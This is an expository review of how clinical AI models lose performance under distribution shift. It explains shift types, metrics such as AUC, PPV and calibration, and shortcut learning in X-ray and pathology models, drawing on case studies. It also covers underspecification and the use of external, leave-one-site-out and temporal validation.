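# Robustness of clinical AI under distribution shift, and its trade-off with benchmark accuracy

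## Distribution shift in medical AI and the measures of performance

Medical AI systems learn statistical patterns from past patients and apply them to new ones. A developer trains a model on images or records from certain hospitals and years, then offers it to clinics whose patients, equipment and practices differ. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Shifts matter because performance measured on one dataset may be a poor guide to performance on another. Robustness, or stability, is the degree to which performance holds up when the data change.

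Three kinds of system recur in the research. Image classifiers take a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole, and return a probability for each possible diagnosis. Risk models take entries from a health record, such as age and diagnosis codes, and return the probability of an event. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained such models to predict death in hospital, using the records of more than 40,000 patients at a single medical centre. Medical language models, the newest of the three, take text, such as a clinical note or a question, and produce text in reply. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* begins its search in January 2023, to match the arrival of highly capable language models.

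### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

A model predicts an outcome y, such as the presence of a tumour, from an input x, such as a scan. The training data follow a joint distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. The patients in the clinic follow a different distribution, P_use(x, y). Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the problem this way for image classifiers and point out that if nothing is known about how the two distributions differ, performance in use can be arbitrarily poor and there is little point in learning from the training data. Progress depends on knowing which parts of the distribution have changed and which have not.

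A joint distribution splits into parts in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Here P(x) is the mix of patients or images, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome for a patient with given findings. P(y) is the prevalence of the condition, and P(x|y) describes how patients with and without it appear in the data.

In a **covariate shift**, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives the example of a model that predicts cardiovascular events over ten years from age and diabetes, and is moved from a general practice to a diabetes clinic. The mix of patients is very different, but one may hope that a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk in both places. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* instead defines covariate shift by the change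 in P(x) alone, because an unmeasured factor can alter both the patient mix and its relation to the outcome. The stricter definition is more useful here because it lets us work out how the shift affects each measure of performance.

In a **prevalence shift** (also "label shift"), P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a model that detects strokes on brain CT scans moves from a general hospital to a stroke centre that receives patients with stroke symptoms. Strokes look the same on the scans, but a much larger share of scans show one. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, note that this shift arises most often when developers over-represent a rare condition in the training set to balance the classes.

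In a **concept shift**, P(y|x) changes. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) mentions improvements in surgical technique, which let more patients survive their operations. A patient now has a lower risk of death than a patient of the same age with the same findings in the old records. A prevalence shift also changes P(y|x), by Bayes' rule, so the term "concept shift" is best kept for changes that a new prevalence cannot explain.

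A move between hospitals rarely fits just one of these categories. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model developed with a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and mostly younger men, then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners and a different range of ages. Both the patient mix and the images change. The researchers treat the change in images separately, as "acquisition shift", because the same anatomy can produce a different image on a different scanner. The combination may also lead the model to learn that image quality predicts cancer. Image quality would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease.

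### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value, AUC and calibration

Whether a distribution shift appears to worsen a model's performance depends on the measure, and the common measures are easiest to understand when applied to one set of patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test data came from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

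ADNEX returns a probability, so a clinician who wants a decision must pick a threshold. At the commonly recommended 10%, the model flagged 578 women as high risk, 414 with cancer and 164 without. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer. Three measures follow from these counts:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
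- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 414 of 578, or 72%.

The modest specificity results partly from choosing a 10% threshold, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Of the three measures, positive predictive value is closest to what a clinician wants to know, because she sees the flag before she knows the diagnosis.

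The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

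*Calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, detects that kind of error. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the condition. ADNEX ranked the women well but underestimated their risks. They had 23% more cancers than its probabilities added up to, and a reader who saw only the AUC would have missed this. According to Collins and colleagues, when a model does poorly on validation, the problem is more likely to be calibration than ranking.

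### Which shift moves which measure

For the pure forms of each shift, theory gives fairly definite answers.

| Shift | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC | Positive predictive value | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | can move | can move | holds, if the model was well calibrated for every kind of patient |
| Prevalence | hold | moves | moves |
| Concept | can move | can move | can move, and usually does |

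The prevalence row is the simplest to derive. Sensitivity looks only at patients with the condition and specificity only at patients without it, so changing the proportions of the two groups affects neither. The AUC depends on the same two groups separately and holds as well. Positive predictive value mixes them. Take a model with sensitivity and specificity both at 90% and apply it to 1,000 patients in each of two clinics:

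| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 45 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 950 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260 = 69% | 45 of 140 = 32% |

In general, with sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence π,

PPV = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)]

Most flags are right in the first clinic, but about two in three are wrong in the second, even though the model is the same. Calibration also suffers. If the software assigns each flagged patient a risk of 69%, that figure is correct in the first clinic but more than double the true risk in the second. Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, does not reveal the change. It is 90% in both clinics because sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

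Under a covariate shift the pattern reverses. The risk of a patient with given findings has not changed, so a model that estimated those risks correctly still does. Van Amsterdam proves this for a model that is perfectly calibrated to begin with, provided the new clinic has no kinds of patient who were absent from the training data. The AUC, however, depends on how widely patients' risks vary. Ranking patients is harder when everyone's risk is near 50% than when many are clearly healthy and many are clearly ill. A lower AUC at a new hospital can therefore result from a different mix of patients rather than a fault in the model.

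Concept shift comes with no such guarantee. After the surgeons improve, a model trained on older operations predicts too many deaths. Its ranking of patients by risk may change little if they all benefited to a similar degree, but will become less accurate if some benefited much more than others.

Van Amsterdam argues that prognostic models usually predict effects from causes, so a new patient mix acts as a covariate shift, while diagnostic models infer a disease from its effects (symptoms, images), so a new mix acts as a prevalence shift. AUC should then vary more between sites for prognostic models. He checked this on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models and found that the variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times larger for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. This matches the prediction, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models,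 and the data included no calibration figures, so the half of the theory that concerns calibration remains untested.

However, systematic reviews find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which is called the spectrum effect. One plausible reason is that places with more disease also see more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so P(x|y) changes along with P(y). *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* makes the related point that sites differ in the prevalence of a disease's causes, and a different mix of causes may well bring a different mix of findings. The "hold" entries in the table are best read as a first approximation.

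Changes in prevalence can have a large effect on some performance measures. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks, then re-sampled the test images until the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew with the mismatch in prevalence between the development and re-sampled data. Without correction, accuracy differed from its value on the development test set by up to 0.18, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, by up to 0.46. AUC remained reliable throughout, as expected, because re-sampling does not change the appearance of each class. Of 53 publications that had used the same datasets, the team found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

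### Benchmarks, internal validation and external validation

Most published scores come from a benchmark, a fixed dataset and measure that research teams use to compare their models. To make one, researchers gather cases and label each one using a biopsy, an expert's reading or the text of a report. They usually divide the cases at random into a training set, a validation set for choosing the model's settings, and a test set that they hold back until the end. The peak benchmark accuracy is the best score anyone reaches on the test set, whatever the measure.

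The way participants are selected for a dataset can introduce distribution shift. In the 2017 Data Science Bowl, entrants predicted from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Dockès and colleagues point out that the people scanned had to meet many criteria, such as being smokers and not having had pneumonia recently. Hospitals do not select their patients this way, so a winning model could easily mistake signs of another disease for cancer.

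Randomly splitting one hospital's patients into training and test sets gives both sets the same distribution, with the same scanners, coding habits and referral patterns. The test score therefore estimates only in-distribution performance, meaning performance on new cases from the same source, however many patients the hospital has. Any local quirk that helps the model in training will also help it in the test. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two sets "independent", and they warn that a disappointed researcher can repeat the split until the result looks better. They generally prefer bootstrapping, which refits the model on many random resamples of the whole dataset, estimates how much the original score overstates the model's performance, and subtracts that amount. Bootstrapping is a better form of internal validation, but it still estimates in-distribution performance.

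External validation tests a finished model on data from an institution or population that was not used to build it. Collins and colleagues cite a study in which two researchers externally validated the Framingham score, a long-established calculator of cardiovascular risk. The score systematically overpredicted risk in men of every age, an error that resampling the original data could not have exposed. Collins and colleagues also note that a good result shows the performance is reproducible if the new patients resemble the original ones, and shows the model can be used in other populations if they differ.

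Good results on a single external dataset are limited evidence that a model is robust. Dockès and colleagues observe that separately collected datasets can share a bias. If severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, every dataset will lack them. Van Amsterdam argues that when AUC and calibration are both unchanged at a new site, the most likely explanation is that the site was too similar to the original to be a real test. He would be more reassured by a diagnostic model whose AUC stayed the same while its calibration changed, because a real change of setting should produce that pattern. In *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026), Li and Plebani argue that any broad claim of performance requires validation across independent sites and populations, because a model trained on one analyser may fail on another even when the blood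 test has the same name and unit.

### What a claim of robustness has to specify

Researchers use "robust" to mean many different things, so two papers can both report a robust model without having tested any of the same properties. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight distinct concepts of robustness in 274 publications, including tolerance of missing data, wrong labels, deliberate attacks and data from new hospitals.

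In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness in terms of a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (how far the modifier changes) and a tolerance (how much the target may change). The target is robust if no change of the modifier within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. A robustness claim about a clinical model therefore needs to specify the performance measure, the shift and its range, and the permitted loss.

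The model with 90% sensitivity and specificity shows why all of these are necessary. If prevalence falls from 20% to 5% and the tolerance is a loss of five percentage points, the model's sensitivity is robust to the shift, but its positive predictive value is not, because it drops by 37 points. Whether the model counts as robust therefore depends on the measure, even for the same software and the same patients. The right tolerance depends on the use, and Freiesleben and Grote expect it to be much tighter for clinical decision support than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent publishers.

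Their definition concerns changes in performance and does not require any particular level of performance. A model that gave every patient the same score would be useless, but it would be perfectly stable because its AUC would be 0.5 in every hospital.

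## Why medical models fail at a new hospital, on a new scanner or in a later year

Medical models commonly do worse on data from somewhere new. The narrative review *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) cites a systematic survey in which most deep learning algorithms for radiological diagnosis scored lower in external than in internal validation. Models fail this way when something in the data changes and they depend on whatever changed. The changes are fairly easy to list, but it is less obvious why a model meant to find a disease should depend on a scanner or a hospital.

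### What changes between hospitals and over time

Dockès and colleagues simulate how scan settings can affect a model that estimates tumour volume from a CT image. The image also depends on the dose of contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue stand out on the scan. The image value is X = Y + M + noise, where Y is the volume and M the dose. If, to simplify their example, every patient in the training data received a dose of 5, the model learns to subtract 5 from the image value. At a clinic that uses a dose of 3, a tumour of volume 10 produces an image value of about 13, and the model returns about 8. The lower dose makes the model underestimate every tumour's volume by about 2.

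Real equipment differs in many more ways. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* lists, among others, the scanner's manufacturer, the slice thickness and the reconstruction method that turns raw measurements into a picture. In pathology, laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and then scan the slides, so the stain and the scanner both affect the colours. An expert may see little difference between two such images, but their pixel values differ, and a classifier computes its answer from those values. Pixel values can also change within one hospital when it replaces a scanner or updates the software.

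A new patient mix causes errors when a model is accurate only for the patients most common in its training data. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, smoked. When tested on older people, models trained on younger people did worse than models trained on older people. A flexible model outperformed a linear one whether or not the training and test groups differed in age. A linear model fits one straight-line relation to everyone, so the line mainly fits the majority in the training data and can be badly wrong for other people.

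Coding changes affect risk models in particular, because diagnosis codes are among their inputs. If a hospital replaces its single code for heart failure with three more specific ones, a model trained on the old code will score new patients with heart failure as if they did not have it, and predict too low a risk for them. Image archives can cause similar problems. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that the archive at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York stored emergency department X-rays in inverted colours, so that air appeared white. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

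Treatment can alter the outcome, as in the earlier example of surgeons whose patients survive more often, and using a model may change how doctors treat patients. Treatment can also change the input. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a chest tube, and many of the positive X-rays in one large public collection already show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than a small pneumothorax. It could then miss the condition in patients who arrive at an emergency department untreated and most need the diagnosis.

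Finally, two hospitals may define the same label differently. A label can come from a radiologist's report, a billing code, a laboratory test or an expert's rereading of the image. Zech and colleagues used X-rays from three sources. At one, curators read the reports and assigned labels by hand. At Mount Sinai, software marked an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. A model trained on those labels learns a loose standard, and at a stricter hospital it will flag patients who are labeled healthy there. Part of the apparent loss of performance then comes from the difference in definitions.

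### Pneumonia detection across three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues tested how much a pneumonia detector depends on the hospital. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's share was high partly because most of its images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly because its labels were loose, but the researchers could not separate the two causes.

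The team trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept the Indiana images for external validation. The AUCs on new images were:

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

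The network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's patients were tested separately. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH. A model can rank all of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital and giving Mount Sinai patients higher scores. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia prevalence, which reached an AUC of 0.861.

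The jointly trained network's score fell to 0.815 in Indiana, though this was the highest of the three Indiana scores. Pooling the training data therefore did not obviously harm the model, but it made the internal score a poor predictor of performance in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, and the 95% confidence interval for its score was 0.745 to 0.885.

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right was one clue, but not a necessary one. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a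 network also separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for a single hospital could use the department as a shortcut.

The most informative experiment changed only the link between hospital and disease. The team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept overall prevalence at 5% while varying how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

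| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC on pooled test set | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The five networks' ranking by internal score is exactly reversed in Indiana, so a developer who picked the network with the best internal score would have picked the one that did worst at the new hospital. The Indiana figures again have wide intervals, roughly 0.09 on either side, so the order of neighbouring rows could be chance. The widening gap between the last two columns is much harder to explain by chance.

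### COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negatives from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to find out what such networks learn.

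Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from a group of hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did much worse on the first, which surprised the researchers, who had expected images from one region to offer fewer shortcuts.

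DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler models showed it too, so the size of the network was not the cause. The datasets also defined positive cases differently. Images chosen for publication probably show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The gap remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

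The researchers looked for the features responsible using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To check whether such features affected predictions, the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted odds. These edits show that such features can change a prediction, but they involved only a few images, so they don't measure how often this decides a diagnosis.

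The study also shows that external validation can miss shortcuts that work in both datasets. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in a similar way in both, so this shortcut still partly worked on the Spanish data. A network can also recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital, which would help it wherever men and women have different infection rates. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, less than the external score alone would suggest.

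How researchers assemble a dataset can affect which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections with classifiers designed to detect particular shortcuts. Differences in sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these tests can still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or positioning.

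### The hospital of origin in pathology foundation models

The networks in both studies learned a specific diagnostic task from labelled images. Many pathology tools now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of mostly unlabelled images. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers train a small classifier on the embeddings for their task. One might hope that such broad training would produce embeddings that don't depend on which hospital an image came from.

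Embeddings from pathology foundation models can still be used to identify the hospital an image came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 of these models on 20,400 small images of lymph node tissue. They predicted each image's hospital by a majority vote among the images with the most similar embeddings. Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers per hospital, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The same method distinguished tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99. A model trained on ordinary photographs also identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.91, so differences between hospitals can be detected without specialised pathology training.

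An embedding can encode which hospital an image came from without causing errors, because a classifier may ignore that information. Grisi and colleagues therefore measured whether the hospital or the tissue type had the stronger influence on the embedding. For each image, they compared the distance to images of the same tissue type from other hospitals with the distance to images of the other tissue type from the same hospital. The second distance was shorter, meaning the hospital had the stronger influence, for 9% of images in the best model, GenBio-PathFM, and 99% in the worst, Hibou-L. Diagnostic accuracy did not reflect this difference. Hibou-L recognised tumours with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, the same as CONCH, which was one of the two models with the highest typical margin by which the second distance exceeded the first. Models with larger margins also tended to lose less performance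 when the researchers trained classifiers on data that contained a shortcut.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) links the hospital signature to mistakes. In tests of ten models, errors in classifying cancers came specifically from confusion with images of other classes from the same hospital.

Much of the difference between hospitals' images may come from their scanners. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, took one model's (Phikon-v2's) embeddings of images from five Dutch hospitals and grouped them by similarity. The groups matched the hospitals moderately well (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but matched the presence of tumour no better than chance (0.00). Images from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud.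 The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and their images formed separate clouds. Phikon-v2 is among the less robust models in both 2026 studies, so this is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

### Underspecification

Models can fail because they rely on shortcuts, but two models trained on the same data may rely on different ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source.

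A small example shows why the test set cannot tell them apart. Let x₁ be a sign of disease in the lung and x₂ a marker on the film, each 0 or 1, and suppose that they always agree in the training data. Consider models of the form

f(x) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

When x₁ = x₂, the output equals x₁ for any value of a, so all these models get the same score in training and on an in-distribution test. At a new hospital, a patient may have the sign but not the marker. The output is then a, which could be 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in another. Both models fit the original data equally well, so incidental details of training determine which one the developer gets.

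One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the eye. The copies differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. The team tested them on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera, and the difference remained significant after the team allowed for the extra variation expected from a smaller sample (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

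D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, and compared accuracy across skin types. The copies differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. For type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark skin, the variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03, 798 images). For type II it was not (p = 0.29, 437 images). They describe these results as exploratory, and one p-value of 0.03 among four skin types is weak evidence, weaker than the retinal result.

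Underspecification differs from a case in which the training data reward a shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so a model must use them to get the best test score. Every copy of the model will then tend to fail in the same way where the ink is absent. With underspecification, only some copies fail. An external validation therefore applies only to the copy researchers tested, and a developer who retrains the same network with a new seed cannot assume the result carries over.

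### Clinicians' behaviour in health records

A risk model trained on health records can learn from the staff's behavior as well as the patient's condition. A blood test result reflects the patient's body, but whether and when a clinician orders the test reflects the clinician's thinking and how the ward runs.

D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning, as part of a broad routine panel of tests. When staff are worried about a patient, they may order extra measurements at other times, often with a smaller panel. A small panel at three in the morning therefore suggests a higher risk before anyone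 has seen the result.

The signal is useful only while staff keep ordering tests in the same way, and that can change even when patients' kidney function does not. If a hospital starts running small panels on everyone at night, the model may raise alarms for patients who are well. If staff shortages end the extra tests, the model may classify patients in danger as routine cases.

To see how much the model relied on such habits, the researchers trained 15 versions, using three types of network and five random seeds for each. On the original test set, the versions scored similarly, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that summarises positive predictive value across levels of sensitivity. The researchers then shifted the time of day of all entries in the test records, and next also removed every blood test outside the small panel. Performance fell and scores varied more between versions, most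 of all with both changes. Some of the fall does not reflect reliance on these habits, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests contained real medical information.

The variation between versions of the model is harder to excuse. On the altered records, one version changed its risk estimates far more than another that differed only in its random seed. Many estimates crossed the alert threshold, mostly for different patients or at different times in the two versions. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test set, so the model did not need the time of day to achieve its score.

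## How stability is measured before a model is used

Developers can look for these weaknesses before a model is used on patients. The most direct way is to test the model on data from another hospital or a later year and compare the results with those on data similar to its training data. Developers who lack such data can alter the data they have, for example by blurring images, or check which kinds of patients in it the model does worst on.

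### The performance gap

The simplest measure of stability is the performance gap. If M is a measure on which higher is better, such as AUC, then

G = M_in − M_out

where M_in is in-distribution performance and M_out is performance on the new data. A model with an AUC of 0.90 on familiar data and 0.84 at another hospital has a gap of 0.06.

A model with a small gap can still perform worse than one with a larger gap. Suppose one model falls from 0.92 to 0.85 at a new hospital, while another scores 0.72 at both the original hospital and the new one. The second model has no gap, but the first ranks patients better at both hospitals. A developer could also shrink G by making a model worse on familiar data, so G means little without M_out.

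The gap also depends on how difficult the new cases are. Ridley's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* reports an experiment with two sets of chest X-rays, one from NIH and one from Rhode Island Hospital. Researchers trained the same type of network on each set to separate normal from abnormal images, then tested both networks on both sets.

| Training data | AUC on NIH images | AUC on Rhode Island images |
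|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |

The NIH network appears to improve when it moves, but a network trained in Rhode Island does better there. Adding and subtracting the local network's score, M_local, splits the gap in two:

G = (M_in − M_local) + (M_local − M_out)

The first part reflects how hard each hospital's images are, and the second is the performance lost by training elsewhere. For the NIH network the parts are −0.060 and 0.036. For the Rhode Island network they are 0.060 and 0.045, so more than half of its fall of 0.105 comes from harder images. The split is approximate because the two training sets may differ in size and quality. A hospital also needs enough labelled images to train its own network before it can make the comparison.

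Calibration needs a separate test, because the AUC reflects only the order of the patients. If a new scanner added 1 to everyone's predicted log odds, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient whose risk was 20% would get a prediction of 40%. A common summary of such errors is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort patients into bins by predicted risk and calculate

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |observed_b − predicted_b|

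where n_b is the number of patients in bin b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the observed frequency and average predicted risk in the bin. In *Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026), researchers scanned 16 pieces of fruit under five MRI protocols and trained classifiers on the images. Calibration proved far more vulnerable than accuracy when the protocol changed. The calibration error reached 0.4 when the outline drawn around the fruit changed as well, which means that predictions were wrong by 40 percentage points on average. Sixteen pieces of fruit are a long way from a clinic, but the set-up did ensure that nothing except the imaging and the outlines had changed.

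### External validation, held-out hospitals and splits by time

In an external validation, researchers first finalize every part of the model, including the image processing and the alert threshold. They then collect data from patients at a new hospital, determine who had the condition, run the model and calculate its performance with confidence intervals. If they adjust the threshold after seeing the results, the test no longer estimates how the model would perform at the next hospital with the same settings.

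Testing a model at another hospital shows how well it works there, but it doesn't identify the cause of a drop in performance, because patients, scanners and labels usually all change together.

A developer with data from several hospitals can run a *leave-one-hospital-out* test. She trains the model on all the hospitals but one, tests it on the one she left out, and repeats this for each hospital. This gives one score per hospital, and the spread of the scores is often more useful than their average. However, the model she sells will normally be a different one, trained on all the data. Since retrained copies can behave differently on new data, the scores are a better measure of her training procedure than of her product. The hospitals may also be too alike to show how the model would perform at a different kind of hospital, for example if they all use the same scanner.

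She must also not choose the model's settings by its score on the hospital she left out, or that score will be too optimistic. Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph node images from five laboratories, has a standard split that avoids this problem. It uses images from three laboratories for training, a fourth for choosing settings and the fifth for the final test.

The same procedure works for scanners or languages. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol lost 0.05 of AUC on average when tested on another. Performance can drop much more across languages. The review *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* includes a study with Czech, Hungarian, American and Colombian data that left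 out one language at a time. Balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%, while guessing would achieve 50%.

In a split by time, researchers train on earlier patients and test on later ones. Unlike a random split, this exposes the model to whatever changed in between, such as new codes or treatments. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained a sepsis model on about 250,000 patient encounters from the first five months of 2023. They tested it on 198,494 encounters in the same health system between March and August 2024. The model ran silently, so clinicians did not see its scores and it could not influence their decisions. Its weekly performance did not decline during the test. However, a split by time covers only changes that have already happened, which is one reason for hospitals to repeat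 local validation after they start using a model.

### How large the drops are

The often-quoted figure that four in five radiology algorithms do worse on external data comes from Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. They searched for studies published between January 2015 and April 2021 that had externally validated a deep learning algorithm, and found 83 studies with 86 algorithms. Of these, 70 (81%) scored lower on the external data. Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the full breakdown:

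| Change on external data | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rose by at least 0.10 | 1.1% |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3.5% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 46.5% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 24.4% |
| Fell by at least 0.10 | 24.4% |

Ridley describes these as differences in AUC, but the abstract refers more loosely to a "unit scale". The publisher's summary of the review by Yu and colleagues also lists the variety of performance measures as a limitation, so "0.10 AUC" may not be exact for every algorithm.

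The 81% is less striking than it sounds, because chance alone would produce a decrease in about half of the comparisons if external performance were no different. The larger changes are better evidence, because 42 algorithms fell by at least 0.05 and only four rose by that much. Publication bias may also have affected the result, since teams have little reason to publish poor results from another hospital. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital cannot use a paper's description of a model to estimate how much performance would drop there.

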